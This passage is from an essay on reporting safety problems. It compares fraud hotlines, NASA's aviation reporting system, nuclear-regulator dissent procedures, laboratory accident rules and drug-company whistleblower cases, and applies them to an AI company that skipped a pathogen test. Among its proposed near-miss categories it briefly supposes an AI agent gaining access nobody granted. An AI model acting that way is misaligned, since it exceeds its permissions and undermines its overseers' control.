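Settling the dispute would take a study that followed everyone who reported a problem, including those who faced no retaliation. Researchers would need to record whom each person told and in what order, because if a manager punishes an employee for reporting internally and she then goes to a regulator, the internal report led to the punishment. They would also have to compare problems of similar seriousness, since people may take the worst ones outside the company. Pay and employment records from before and after the report would be more reliable than people's own judgement of why they missed a promotion. It would also help to know how often internal and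 external reports got the problem fixed.

Some surveys already include reporters who suffered no retaliation. IBAC, the anti-corruption commission of the Australian state of Victoria, published research in which people who had reported wrongdoing said managers or colleagues treated them badly in 41% of cases and described some negative repercussion in 81%. According to ANZSOG, a school of government, the project drew on more than 17,000 respondents in 46 agencies across Australia and New Zealand. Jaeger reports that in ECI's global surveys of 2020 and 2023, 46% of people who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation. These overall rates suggest that the danger is considerable, but researchers would have to break them down by where people reported first to determine which route is safer.

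Heavier use of internal hotlines had no association with the number of reports to regulators, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary of the hotline study. This doesn't support the worry that internal channels keep problems away from regulators, or that a busy channel is a sign of trouble that will soon reach regulators.

Very large rewards for external whistleblowers may also make whistleblowing less likely. In an economic model described in Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, such rewards discourage communication inside the company, so employees don't get the information they would need to recognise a problem. The tester learned why the folder was empty because a colleague was willing to tell her. He might have said nothing if any colleague could claim a large reward for reporting it. This is a prediction from a model, though, and an AI employee with no such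 reward on offer has little reason to worry about it.

### From fraud to safety judgements

The case for encouraging tips is strongest for fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases that its members have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, followed by internal audit (15%) and management review (13%). Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered about 24% of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55).

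In the ACFE cases, organisations with a hotline or similar channel had a median loss of $100,000 and found the fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Companies that set up hotlines probably have other good controls too, so the hotline may explain only part of the difference. The cases also include only frauds that somebody found and a professional examiner investigated. If tips are good at exposing some kinds of fraud and useless for others, the data will mostly leave out the kinds that tips don't expose.

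Tips are also relatively slow. Frauds exposed by a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with seven for those caught by automated transaction monitoring and six for those caught by surveillance. An AI company may release several models in a year, so it would be unwise to rely on tips for problems that a routine check could catch. In the tester's case, a system that blocked the release while the pathogen folder was empty would have worked better than a hotline.

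Fraud also differs from technical safety problems in ways that make tips about it more effective. ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources, so the employer is the victim and usually wants to know. But when a team skips a safety test to meet a deadline, the company releases its product sooner, and the executive who receives the warning may be the one who set the deadline.

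Colleagues can often spot fraud without special knowledge. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners lists warning signs such as being unusually close to a supplier and refusing to take holidays. Customers and suppliers can also see some fraud, and they provide about a third of the tips. But no customer could tell from using an AI model that its developer had skipped a pathogen test. Colleagues may also miss the problem, because an engineer who has badly underestimated a risk may behave just like one who has judged it correctly.

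Investigators can also usually establish whether fraud took place, for example by checking an invoice against bank records. But if a researcher reports that a model is too dangerous to release, equally competent colleagues may disagree, and the absence of a disaster won't show who was right. A reviewer used to fraud cases might mark such a report "unsubstantiated" and close it, when the sensible response would be to run more tests.

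The fraud evidence is therefore most relevant to AI safety reports that depend on a checkable fact, such as whether the team ran a test or whether the company published the true result. The tester's report is mostly of this kind, because anyone with access can look in the folder. A colleague's claim that the company had run the pathogen test but made it too easy would be much harder to confirm, because a reviewer would need to understand the biology to judge it.

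## Reporting systems in aviation, nuclear regulation and laboratories

Many safety problems start with an honest mistake, and the person who made it often knows most about it. Others start with a disagreement between experts in which nobody has broken a rule. Aviation, nuclear regulation and laboratory science have reporting systems meant for such problems, whereas fraud hotlines are meant to catch wrongdoers.

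### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots about the near miss, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

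The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It soon asked NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

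Anyone can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but most reports come from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. Two analysts screen each one within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and may phone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it, keeps no copy, and removes anything else that could identify the person. The analysts are mostly former or current aviation professionals, and NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

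The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It received 8,846 in February 2026, and NASA says the monthly total now generally exceeds 10,000. If a report describes a hazard that should be fixed, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. Other reports go into a public database or a newsletter that gets over 1.5 million reads a year.

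One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. An FAA office found that the controllers' chart and the published en-route chart gave different directions for it, so a crew could have turned the opposite way from what the controller expected. The FAA said it would correct the charts within months. Probably no one would have reported this to a misconduct hotline, because neither the crew nor the controller had done anything wrong.

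Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator won't ask NASA who filed a report or use the report to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if she meets these conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
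- The event involved no crime or accident and didn't show that she was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she reported the event to NASA within ten days.

NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the person who filed the report as proof of filing. NASA leaves names on reports of crimes and accidents. It forwards crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the accident investigators and the FAA.

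NASA accepts that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. It credits the system with contributing to several reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from distractions at critical stages of a flight, but this is NASA's account of its own programme. Funding also limits what the analysts can do. In an old InvestigateWest article, the system's then director said that its budget had been flat since 1997 and that staff fully processed only about 20% of reports.

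### When the reports came in and nobody acted

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Before the collision, several reporting systems had together received an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport, according to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings that Price (2026) presented in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. Some reports described helicopters flying above their recommended altitude, as in the accident. ABC News also found accounts of such near misses in NASA's reporting system.

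The reports seem to have captured only a fraction of the close calls. Position data showed an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, or about 67 a year. Even if each report described a different one of these encounters, people reported only about a quarter of them. The Army's safety system had no record of any near misses.

More reports might not have helped, because the organisations involved knew little about one another's data and had no standard definition of a close encounter. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA didn't analyse its data enough or act on recommendations from local controllers. Price also reported a fear of retaliation in the FAA's air traffic organisation. Controllers had been able to report confidentially to NASA for fifty years, but they evidently still didn't feel safe raising problems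 with their own managers.

### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

Since 1980, the year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a procedure for deciding who is right when experts disagree. NASA's analysts don't have to make that decision.

If an NRC engineer thinks the agency has underestimated the risk of flooding at a reactor, the agency expects her to discuss it with her supervisor first. If that fails, she can file a "differing professional opinion" against a settled position, or a "nonconcurrence" if the document is still a draft. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of dissent procedures at six US agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes how the NRC handled differing professional opinions at the time. A panel of at least three people studied each case. Where feasible, they came from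 outside the chain of command and knew the subject, and one was supposed to come from a list the employee supplied. Everyone first agreed on a written summary of the dispute. The panel then reported to a senior manager, who made the decision, and the employee could appeal it. Employees could also stay anonymous by having a surrogate deal with the panel.

The NRC (2023) requires the manager to give reasons for the decision. The agency set a goal of 135 business days, about six months, for deciding a case and 77 for an appeal. In March 2026 it cut the first goal to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A new screening tool ranks each dissent by its importance to safety, and reviewers now set aside their other work until they finish. Two trials took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were nonconcurrences,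 which had historically taken 59. They are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a panel could re-examine a settled position.

The old process was slow. Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, and the agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay. But in a 2018 survey cited by the Project On Government Oversight, most dissenters cared more about whether the process was effective than about how long it took.

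In 2019 an employee's dissent about reactor fuel led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to clarify its policies, but only after he appealed an initial rejection. The agency's head of operations thanked him in writing.

Other dissenters reported negative consequences. In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents who had filed nonconcurrences said they had received a worse performance rating as a result. One regional director who filed a differing professional opinion wrote that senior executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs". In 2016, 100% of respondents who had filed differing professional opinions reported negative consequences. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, pointed out that this could be a single person. This caution is more persuasive because Lochbaum worked for an advocacy group critical of the NRC.

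The 2015 survey of the whole agency is better evidence, because such surveys typically had response rates of nearly 80%. In it, only 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* stressed that the study that compiled these results did not represent the agency's conclusions. But the NRC acted on seven of the study's nine recommendations, including one for a neutral way to examine retaliation claims.

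Few people use either procedure. Between 2010 and 2018 the NRC received about three differing professional opinions and 15 nonconcurrences a year, and by 2026 the combined annual total had fallen to about ten or fewer. As with hotlines, a low number is ambiguous. Harrison warned against using it to judge whether the programme works.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War so that diplomats could send disagreements over foreign policy directly to senior officials. The first instructions, in November 1971, didn't require anyone to act on a message. The head of an internal discussion forum objected, and in April 1972 the department made the Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff responsible for handling dissents, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *The State Department Dissent Channel*. The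 Congressional Research Service (2017) reports that the staff has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply.

A deadline for replying doesn't guarantee a useful reply. Several former diplomats told the Project On Government Oversight that responses may just restate existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the US embassy's political strategy in Iraq, couldn't recall getting a formal response. He learned much later that officials had seen merit in his memo, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

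The Congressional Research Service judged from the few public messages that dissents may rarely affect policy. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) says that recent ones have led to new policies, but those messages are still classified, so outsiders can't check. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes criticised the confusing division of responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan and proposed a better way to organise the work. His message reached the Secretary of State and, according to an award citation from the diplomats' association, prompted a rethink. A dissent against a president's main policies is much less likely to succeed. In 2017 more than 1,000 staff signed a message against the travel ban on several Muslim-majority countries. After it leaked, the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go".

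Apart from a surge in the late 1970s, diplomats have used the State Department's Dissent Channel only five to ten times a year. The department forbids retaliation, but its promotion system gives managers an easy way to retaliate, because diplomats who aren't promoted in time lose their jobs. In the 1990s the inspector general confirmed that Jean Kennedy Smith, the US ambassador to Ireland, had retaliated against two subordinates for using the channel. She received a formal reprimand and kept her job.

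### Laboratory accidents

An institution usually has to report a laboratory accident to the government, whether or not any employee complains. In the United States, this duty depends on the organism, the type of experiment and who funds it.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs with the Department of Agriculture, covers a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins, such as Ebola virus and anthrax bacteria. A laboratory must notify the program immediately if it loses one of them, or if a release exposes a worker or gets past the main containment barriers. It then has seven days to file a full report.

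The *NIH Guidelines*, from the National Institutes of Health, cover experiments with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions that receive NIH money for such work. These institutions must report significant accidents and illnesses within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. Each must also have an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, including two with no other connection to the institution, to review experiments. Since June 2025 the NIH has required institutions to publish their committees' minutes.

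A company that studies unmodified tuberculosis bacteria with its own money can fall outside both schemes, since the bacteria aren't on the select agent list and the company has no NIH grant. General rules on workplace safety and infectious disease still apply if a worker falls ill. But a researcher who drops a flask and stays healthy may have no federal body to report the accident to, so other laboratories won't learn from it.

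Nobody knows how many laboratory infections occur. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2024), Blacksell and colleagues found 309 infected people in the published record. That is about 14 a year worldwide, which is more likely to reflect how seldom laboratories publish infections than how seldom they occur. The clearest measure of this gap is an old one, from Sulkin and Pike's *Survey of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (1951). They surveyed about 5,000 US laboratories and learned of 1,342 infections, only a third of which had appeared in the literature.

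Some laboratory infections go unreported because nobody notices the accident that caused them. Pike's 1976 review of 3,921 cases linked fewer than a fifth to a known accident. Protecting people who report spills wouldn't reveal infections from unnoticed accidents, but routine health checks and air monitoring might.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It directed the White House science office to write a policy requiring federally funded institutions to report "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. This would tell the public which projects exist, but it would not create a system for reporting accidents or near misses. The order also allows the government to bar institutions that break the rules from federal life-science grants for up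 to five years. That penalty may deter forbidden research, but it also gives institutions a strong reason not to look closely at doubtful cases. The NIH soon told grant holders to identify affected projects, but the science office missed the order's 120-day deadline for the new policy in September 2025.

### What each design gets right

| System | Who reads the report | Protection for the reporter | What she gets back | Who learns from it |
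|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA, which is independent of the regulator and the airlines | Removal of names; limited waiver of FAA penalties | A dated receipt | The whole industry |
| NRC differing professional opinion | A panel, then a senior NRC manager | Ban on retaliation; optional surrogate | A decision with reasons, and an appeal | The public, if she asks and managers agree |
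| Dissent Channel | The Secretary of State's policy staff | Ban on retaliation | A reply within 30 to 60 working days | Usually only officials |
| US laboratory accident reports | A federal regulator or funder | No waiver like the FAA's | No comparable promise, since the institution files the report | Mostly the regulator or funder |

NASA's system is the most independent and the best at sharing lessons, but it does not guarantee an answer to the person who files a report. An answer matters less to a pilot who has described a confusing chart than to an engineer who thinks her agency has misjudged a reactor. The engineer needs a reasoned decision, which is hard to give her without involving people who can work out who she is. The NRC's use of a surrogate solves only part of this problem, because in a small technical field her argument may identify her.

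The two dissent procedures protect least against career harm. They forbid retaliation, but the organisation that decides the dissenter's next job generally has her name. NASA prevents much of this retaliation by not keeping names.

### Would they work at an AI company?

Blame-free reporting would suit many mistakes at AI companies. Suppose an engineer accidentally gives an AI agent access to live customer systems and notices before it does any damage. If she expects a reprimand, she may quietly remove the access, and nobody else will learn how easy the mistake was to make. Her company could promise not to discipline engineers who report such mistakes within ten days. The promise would have to come from the company, because AI engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend and the discipline they fear is from their employer.

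The team skipped the pathogen test deliberately, to save time, so it would not qualify for relief under the aviation rule, which excludes deliberate violations. It shouldn't qualify at an AI company either, or a launch team could break a safety promise and avoid punishment by reporting it. The tester who found the empty folder did nothing wrong, but she could still benefit from a system that removed her name.

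AI companies would also have to define what counts as a near miss. Aviation had no standard definition of a close encounter, even though the distance between two aircraft is measurable, and "the model behaved dangerously" is much vaguer. A company could start with checkable events, such as a release without a required test, an agent that gained access nobody had granted, or a safeguard that someone left switched off. This list would miss behaviour nobody had anticipated, so staff would also need a way to report anything that worried them.

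AI companies may not want to share near-miss reports with rivals, because the reports could reveal how they train their models or embarrass them before a launch. Airlines compete too, but NASA gets most of its reports from individuals and doesn't need an airline's consent. An AI company's employee who reported this way would probably break her confidentiality agreement, so the company would first have to permit it in writing. New laws require some developers to report certain serious incidents to the government, but a near-miss system would need far more reports than those laws are likely to produce.

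Removing names from reports would also work less well in AI. A report about a confusing chart could come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train frontier models, so an unusual detail could reveal which one was involved. The organisation receiving the reports could wait several months and publish similar cases from different companies together. It would still have to send urgent warnings immediately, even if rivals could guess where they came from.

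An AI reporting system would also receive far fewer reports. If it received 560 a year and issued alerts at aviation's rate of one for every 280 reports, it would issue two alerts a year. The rate might be much higher in a young industry with more undiscovered hazards, but analysts probably couldn't rely on patterns across thousands of similar events. They would have to investigate individual reports in depth, more like an NRC panel.

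Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that a hypothetical government project to build very powerful AI use a process close to the NRC's. Staff could take safety disputes to a panel, perhaps drawn from the internal audit team, with a surrogate to keep them anonymous and a right of appeal. The proposal rightly calls for a decision instead of just a reply, because most of these disputes would be technical. In a private company, though, the panel would need protection from executives who wanted to release the model.

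The NRC's old timetable of 135 business days would be too slow for a launch due next week, and even its new one could delay a release by a month. Screening disputes by importance would help in some cases, but it could fail in the tester's. Nobody can rank the danger of a missing pathogen result with much confidence, because the test was supposed to measure that danger.

NASA's procedure for its own engineering disputes would be a better fit. According to the Project On Government Oversight, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their competing recommendations, or present them orally if the matter is urgent. The decision usually waits until they have done this, and a manager can go ahead sooner only by acknowledging the risk and accepting responsibility for it. At the tester's company, an executive could still release the model without the pathogen test, but would have to sign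 a statement accepting responsibility for the risk.

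## What happened to internal warnings in drug and biotech companies

Drug makers have had compliance departments and a strict regulator for decades, so a warning about a drug ought to be more likely to succeed than one about an AI model. The easiest cases to study are the ones where the warning failed and somebody sued. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 whistleblowers from 17 fraud cases that drug makers settled between 2001 and 2009. All had brought qui tam suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Most of the cases concerned inflated prices, kickbacks or the promotion of drugs for unapproved uses, though a few involved hidden safety problems.

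Twenty-two of the 26 whistleblowers had worked for the company they accused, and 18 of these insiders first tried to fix the problem internally. One raised it with the head of their department and eventually with the chief executive. Twelve of the insiders said managers dismissed their complaints and ordered them to follow instructions. Four said managers assured them that the conduct was legal.

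Eighteen insiders also described pressure from their companies. Five lost their jobs, and five said their company kept them from getting work elsewhere. Companies gave others harder sales territories, which made their targets difficult to meet and provided a pretext for firing them. At least eight described devastating financial losses, and by the end only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry. Their suits took an average of 4.9 years and paid a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees. Most thought this too little for what they had been through, although 22 of the 26 still felt they had done something important.

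Sixteen of the 22 insiders discovered the problem after changing jobs, usually by joining a new company. Newcomers may notice more because they aren't yet used to how things are done. They also have the fewest allies and the least standing with managers.

All 26 whistleblowers said the prospect of a reward had not motivated them. They cited integrity, justice, public safety and fear of being blamed themselves. Drug & Device Law, a blog by lawyers who defend drug companies, found this laughable. It also objected that the researchers had interviewed no manufacturers, no prosecutors and no unsuccessful whistleblowers. Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledged that the interviewees may have given answers that flattered themselves, and that whistleblowers who lost their cases had probably fared worse.

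The lawyers are right to doubt the stated motives, but a whistleblower who wanted the money could still have told her manager the truth. The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Like Beri and Baker's sample of famous whistleblowers, this sample leaves out companies that fixed the fault after the first complaint, so it shows how internal warnings fail but not how often. Four better-known cases have the same bias, but their records are detailed enough to follow each warning step by step.

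### GlaxoSmithKline's Cidra plant

In 2002 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) made about $5.5 billion worth of drugs at its plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico. That July the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the company a warning letter about the plant. The agency also said it would not approve two new drugs, including the diabetes treatment Avandamet, until it had reinspected the plant. GSK sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager, to lead a clean-up team of more than 100 people.

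Eckard gives the fullest account of what followed in the *Third Amended Complaint* (2015), which her lawyers, Getnick & Getnick, wrote for her suit. She asked the plant's quality manager to report any problems that the FDA had missed. On 14 August the manager listed 283 overdue investigations into manufacturing faults and over 20,000 pieces of equipment in urgent need of calibration. Staff had also found nine mix-ups in which tablets of different drugs or strengths got into the same container. Yet the plant had told the FDA that similar mix-ups reported by customers couldn't have happened there.

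Eckard phoned a vice president for quality that day and the head of global quality the next. She recommended that GSK stop shipping drugs from Cidra, halt production for two weeks and tell the FDA about the mix-ups. She had no authority to order any of this, and she alleges that the executives who had it failed to act because they wanted the approvals. The FDA approved Avandamet in October. The plant's managers then asked to take over the clean-up from her.

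According to Getnick & Getnick (2014), Eckard reported in April 2003 that Avandamet tablets had been too strong or too weak since the launch, and suggested a possible recall. GSK dismissed her the next month, calling it a redundancy. She then took her concerns to its compliance department. According to City A.M.'s *GSK whistleblower tried to spill the beans to boss in 2003*, she also phoned the chief executive's office in July and went to the FDA in August. GSK declined to say whether the chief executive knew about her call.

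In March 2005 the FDA seized the plant's stocks of Avandamet and the antidepressant Paxil CR, the largest seizure in its history. In October 2010 a GSK subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to distributing adulterated drugs, meaning drugs made in breach of manufacturing standards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million* described Paxil CR tablets that could split, leaving a patient with a piece containing no active drug. Prosecutors also alleged that the plant had a longstanding problem with mix-ups. Eckard received about $96 million.

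GSK denied retaliating against her. In a statement quoted in PharmTech's *GSK Whistleblower Case Gets TV Airing* (2011), it said it had been working with the FDA to improve the plant since 2001, before she arrived, and that there was no indication that patients had been harmed. The guilty plea confirms that the plant broke manufacturing standards, but it doesn't show why she lost her job.

### Ranbaxy

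Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker in 2004, when its new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Dinesh Thakur, who managed research information, to check the data behind the company's drug approvals around the world. According to a 2013 Fortune magazine investigation, Thakur's team found invented or missing data for drugs sold in dozens of countries. Kumar presented the findings to a board committee that October. The directors didn't act on them, and Kumar soon resigned.

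Fortune reported that the company then accused Thakur of looking at pornography on his office computer, which he denied. He resigned in April 2005 and wrote to the FDA under a false name that August. FDA inspectors visited one of the plants early in 2006, but the agency didn't block imports of Ranbaxy's drugs until September 2008, when it stopped more than 30 products from two plants.

Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013, and the company paid $500 million in total. Thakur received about $48 million. The company admitted giving the FDA false dates for stability tests, which check whether a drug stays effective on the shelf. Staff had run some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, instead of months apart as required. Ranbaxy's chief executive said the company was disappointed by its past conduct and had since improved.

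Thakur's case is worrying because so much went right inside the company. A senior manager took the problem seriously, a team gathered detailed evidence, and directors saw it. But the directors were being asked to withdraw products that earned money in many countries, and nobody outside the company knew they had seen the evidence.

### Theranos

Theranos, a start-up founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, both recent graduates, joined in 2013. They saw the company's Edison machines repeatedly fail quality checks, in which staff test a sample whose correct result they already know. Cheung later testified that colleagues deleted outlying results so that a machine would pass.

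Shultz also worried about proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends every laboratory the same samples and compares their results. Laboratories have to test these samples the same way they test patients' blood, but Theranos ran them on ordinary commercial machines. Shultz wrote to New York's health department under a false name, and an official confirmed that the practice he described would break the rules.

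In April 2014 Tyler Shultz emailed his concerns to Holmes. The company's president, Ramesh Balwani, who oversaw the laboratory, replied. According to The Wall Street Journal, Balwani belittled Shultz's grasp of statistics and laboratory science and said he had replied at such length only because of Shultz's grandfather, George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. Tyler Shultz resigned, as did Cheung, who had also taken her concerns to Balwani. Both talked to George Shultz, but he believed Holmes.

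Both later talked to a Wall Street Journal reporter, and in September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates US medical laboratories. Theranos's lawyers accused Tyler Shultz of revealing trade secrets, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his defence. He was right about the Edison machines, and in 2016 Theranos voided two years of their results. CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate the same year. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022, although Holmes's jury acquitted her of defrauding patients.

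### Ventavia

Brook Jackson's claims are more disputed. In September 2020 Ventavia Research Group, a contractor that ran three Texas sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, hired her as a regional director. Truncale (2023) summarised her allegations in a ruling on her lawsuit, *United States of America ex rel. Brooks Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. She alleged that Ventavia put papers showing who got the vaccine and who got the placebo into 1,200 participants' charts, where staff who were not supposed to know could see them. She also alleged that it injected some people before they had consented and falsified records to hide this.

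Jackson says she raised problems with her supervisor and the chief operating officer throughout her 18 days at Ventavia. Her supervisor usually asked her for an email or a list of the participants affected. On 17 September she went through nearly all the problems on a call with five managers and recommended that Ventavia stop enrolling participants. Ventavia paused enrolment that day. On 25 September she contacted the FDA. Ventavia fired her a few hours later, saying she was not a "good fit", and soon resumed enrolment.

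Ventavia told news outlets that Jackson had not worked on the trial. The BMJ, the medical journal that had published her account in *Researcher blows the whistle on data integrity issues in Pfizer’s vaccine trial* (Thacker, 2021), replied that her documents showed she had. Two other former employees supported broad aspects of her complaint, according to The Wire Science. In The BMJ's *Responses to BMJ investigation*, Pfizer said it had received an anonymous complaint about Ventavia that September, made the necessary corrections and found nothing that would invalidate the data.

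Even if Jackson was right about the sites, the trial's main result could still be right. About 1,500 of the 43,661 participants (3.4%) enrolled at Ventavia's sites. The published analysis counted 162 COVID-19 cases in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, which gives an effectiveness of about 95%. If Ventavia's participants caught the disease at the average rate, they would account for about six of the placebo cases. If the vaccine had done nothing at those sites, and Ventavia had missed six more cases among the people who received it, the vaccine group would have had 14 cases and effectiveness would still have been about 91%. But Ventavia could still have failed to report a rare side effect, and treating people without their consent would still be wrong.

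A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Jackson's lawsuit in full on 13 November 2026 (Willett 2026, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*). The government had asked to end the fraud claims, arguing that they lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy. The court also rejected her claim that Ventavia had fired her in retaliation. According to Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit* (2026), a summary by a law firm that advises employers, the judges called the timing of her firing "suspicious", but she had not alleged that Ventavia knew about her contact with the FDA, or that her reports concerned fraud against the government. The courts never held a trial on whether her allegations were true.

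Another recent case went better for the whistleblower. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million, without a finding of liability, to settle claims that it had sold US agencies machines with weak cybersecurity. The former Illumina director who brought the suit received $1.9 million. The government argued that it didn't matter whether anyone had hacked the machines, because Illumina had misrepresented how secure they were. The former director succeeded partly by presenting a safety problem as a false statement to a customer, which Jackson had not done in her complaints to her managers.

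### Who answered the warnings

In three of the four cases, the people who answered the warning were responsible for the work it was about. Balwani oversaw the Theranos laboratory and replied to the email about it. Jackson complained about trial sites to the managers who ran them. Eckard reported to quality executives outside the plant, but she says the executives who could stop production were also trying to get the plant through an inspection, and the plant's managers later took over the clean-up. A company has to ask such managers for their side, since they know the work best, but someone else should decide whether their explanation is good enough.

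All four companies also treated the warning, at least in part, as a question about the employee. Balwani questioned Shultz's competence, Ranbaxy accused Thakur of misconduct, GSK declared Eckard redundant and Ventavia decided that Jackson didn't fit. Some of these decisions may have been honest. GSK, for example, had recently been formed by a merger, and companies often cut jobs after mergers. But even a justified dismissal would not have fixed the uncalibrated equipment at Cidra. A company could avoid much of this confusion by having someone outside the employee's management chain check the technical claim before it decides anything about her job.

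An outside audit would also help a company that has done nothing wrong. If Ventavia had asked an outside auditor to review the charts before it fired Jackson, it would now have much better evidence that her complaints were unfounded, assuming they were.

Theranos is the clearest case of a board that relied on management's account. Its directors included famous statesmen and generals but few people who knew how to run a laboratory. One director, George Shultz, heard the warning from two employees, one of them his grandson, but had no independent way to judge it. He could have asked for the quality records or hired an outside laboratory to repeat some of the tests. Ranbaxy's directors, by contrast, had detailed evidence from their own head of research and didn't act on it. In both cases, a direct route to the board would have helped little unless the board also had expert advice and a reason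 to act.

It isn't clear what GSK's board knew about Cidra. At Ventavia, Pfizer may have heard only management's version. Jackson alleges that an executive told staff to explain the enrolment pause to Pfizer as a sensible response to reaching capacity, without mentioning the violations. If so, Pfizer would have seen the pause as good planning rather than as a serious warning.

Directors who see only a company's written policies and legal warnings may also wrongly think it is behaving well. In *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals*, Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert (2011) studied 41 whistleblower complaints about companies that promoted drugs for unapproved uses. Twenty-five of the complaints described efforts to hide the practice. In 16 of those 25, company lawyers had warned staff against such promotion, but staff generally thought the warnings were there so the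 company could deny responsibility later, and managers often gave spoken orders that contradicted them. These were allegations by people who were suing, although the Justice Department had found the cases strong enough to take over.

### What inspectors added

CMS inspectors had the power to make Theranos show them its records of the failed quality checks, which Cheung could only describe. They arrived in September 2015, the month she wrote to them, and returned in November. In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that its laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy, so the dispute no longer depended on whether a recent graduate understood statistics. One problem was with a blood-clotting test that doctors use to set doses of blood thinners, where a wrong result can cause a stroke or dangerous bleeding.

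At Ranbaxy, FDA inspectors found refrigerated drug samples that should have been stored at the temperature and humidity listed in the company's applications. Drugs usually break down more slowly in the cold, so tests on these samples could have made their shelf life look longer than it was. Thakur had spent months comparing documents, but documents probably would not have shown where the samples were. Similarly, the tester at the AI company could tell a regulator that the pathogen folder was empty, but only someone with legal power to enter the company could demand the launch team's messages or run the missing test on the model.

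Inspectors can also miss a lot when nobody tells them where to look. According to *Bad Blood*, a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou, an inspector who visited Theranos in late 2013 saw a laboratory full of commercial machines. The Edisons were downstairs, and Balwani had told staff not to go in or out during the visit. The FDA approved Avandamet after an inspection at Cidra that, according to Eckard, did not uncover how bad the problems were.

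An inspector's report can fail in much the same way as an employee's if the officials who receive it are too ready to believe the company. According to Eckard's complaint, the FDA investigator who visited Cidra in 2001 recommended a warning letter, but the agency accepted GSK's answers after meeting with the company. The FDA sent the letter only after another inspection found more violations in 2002.

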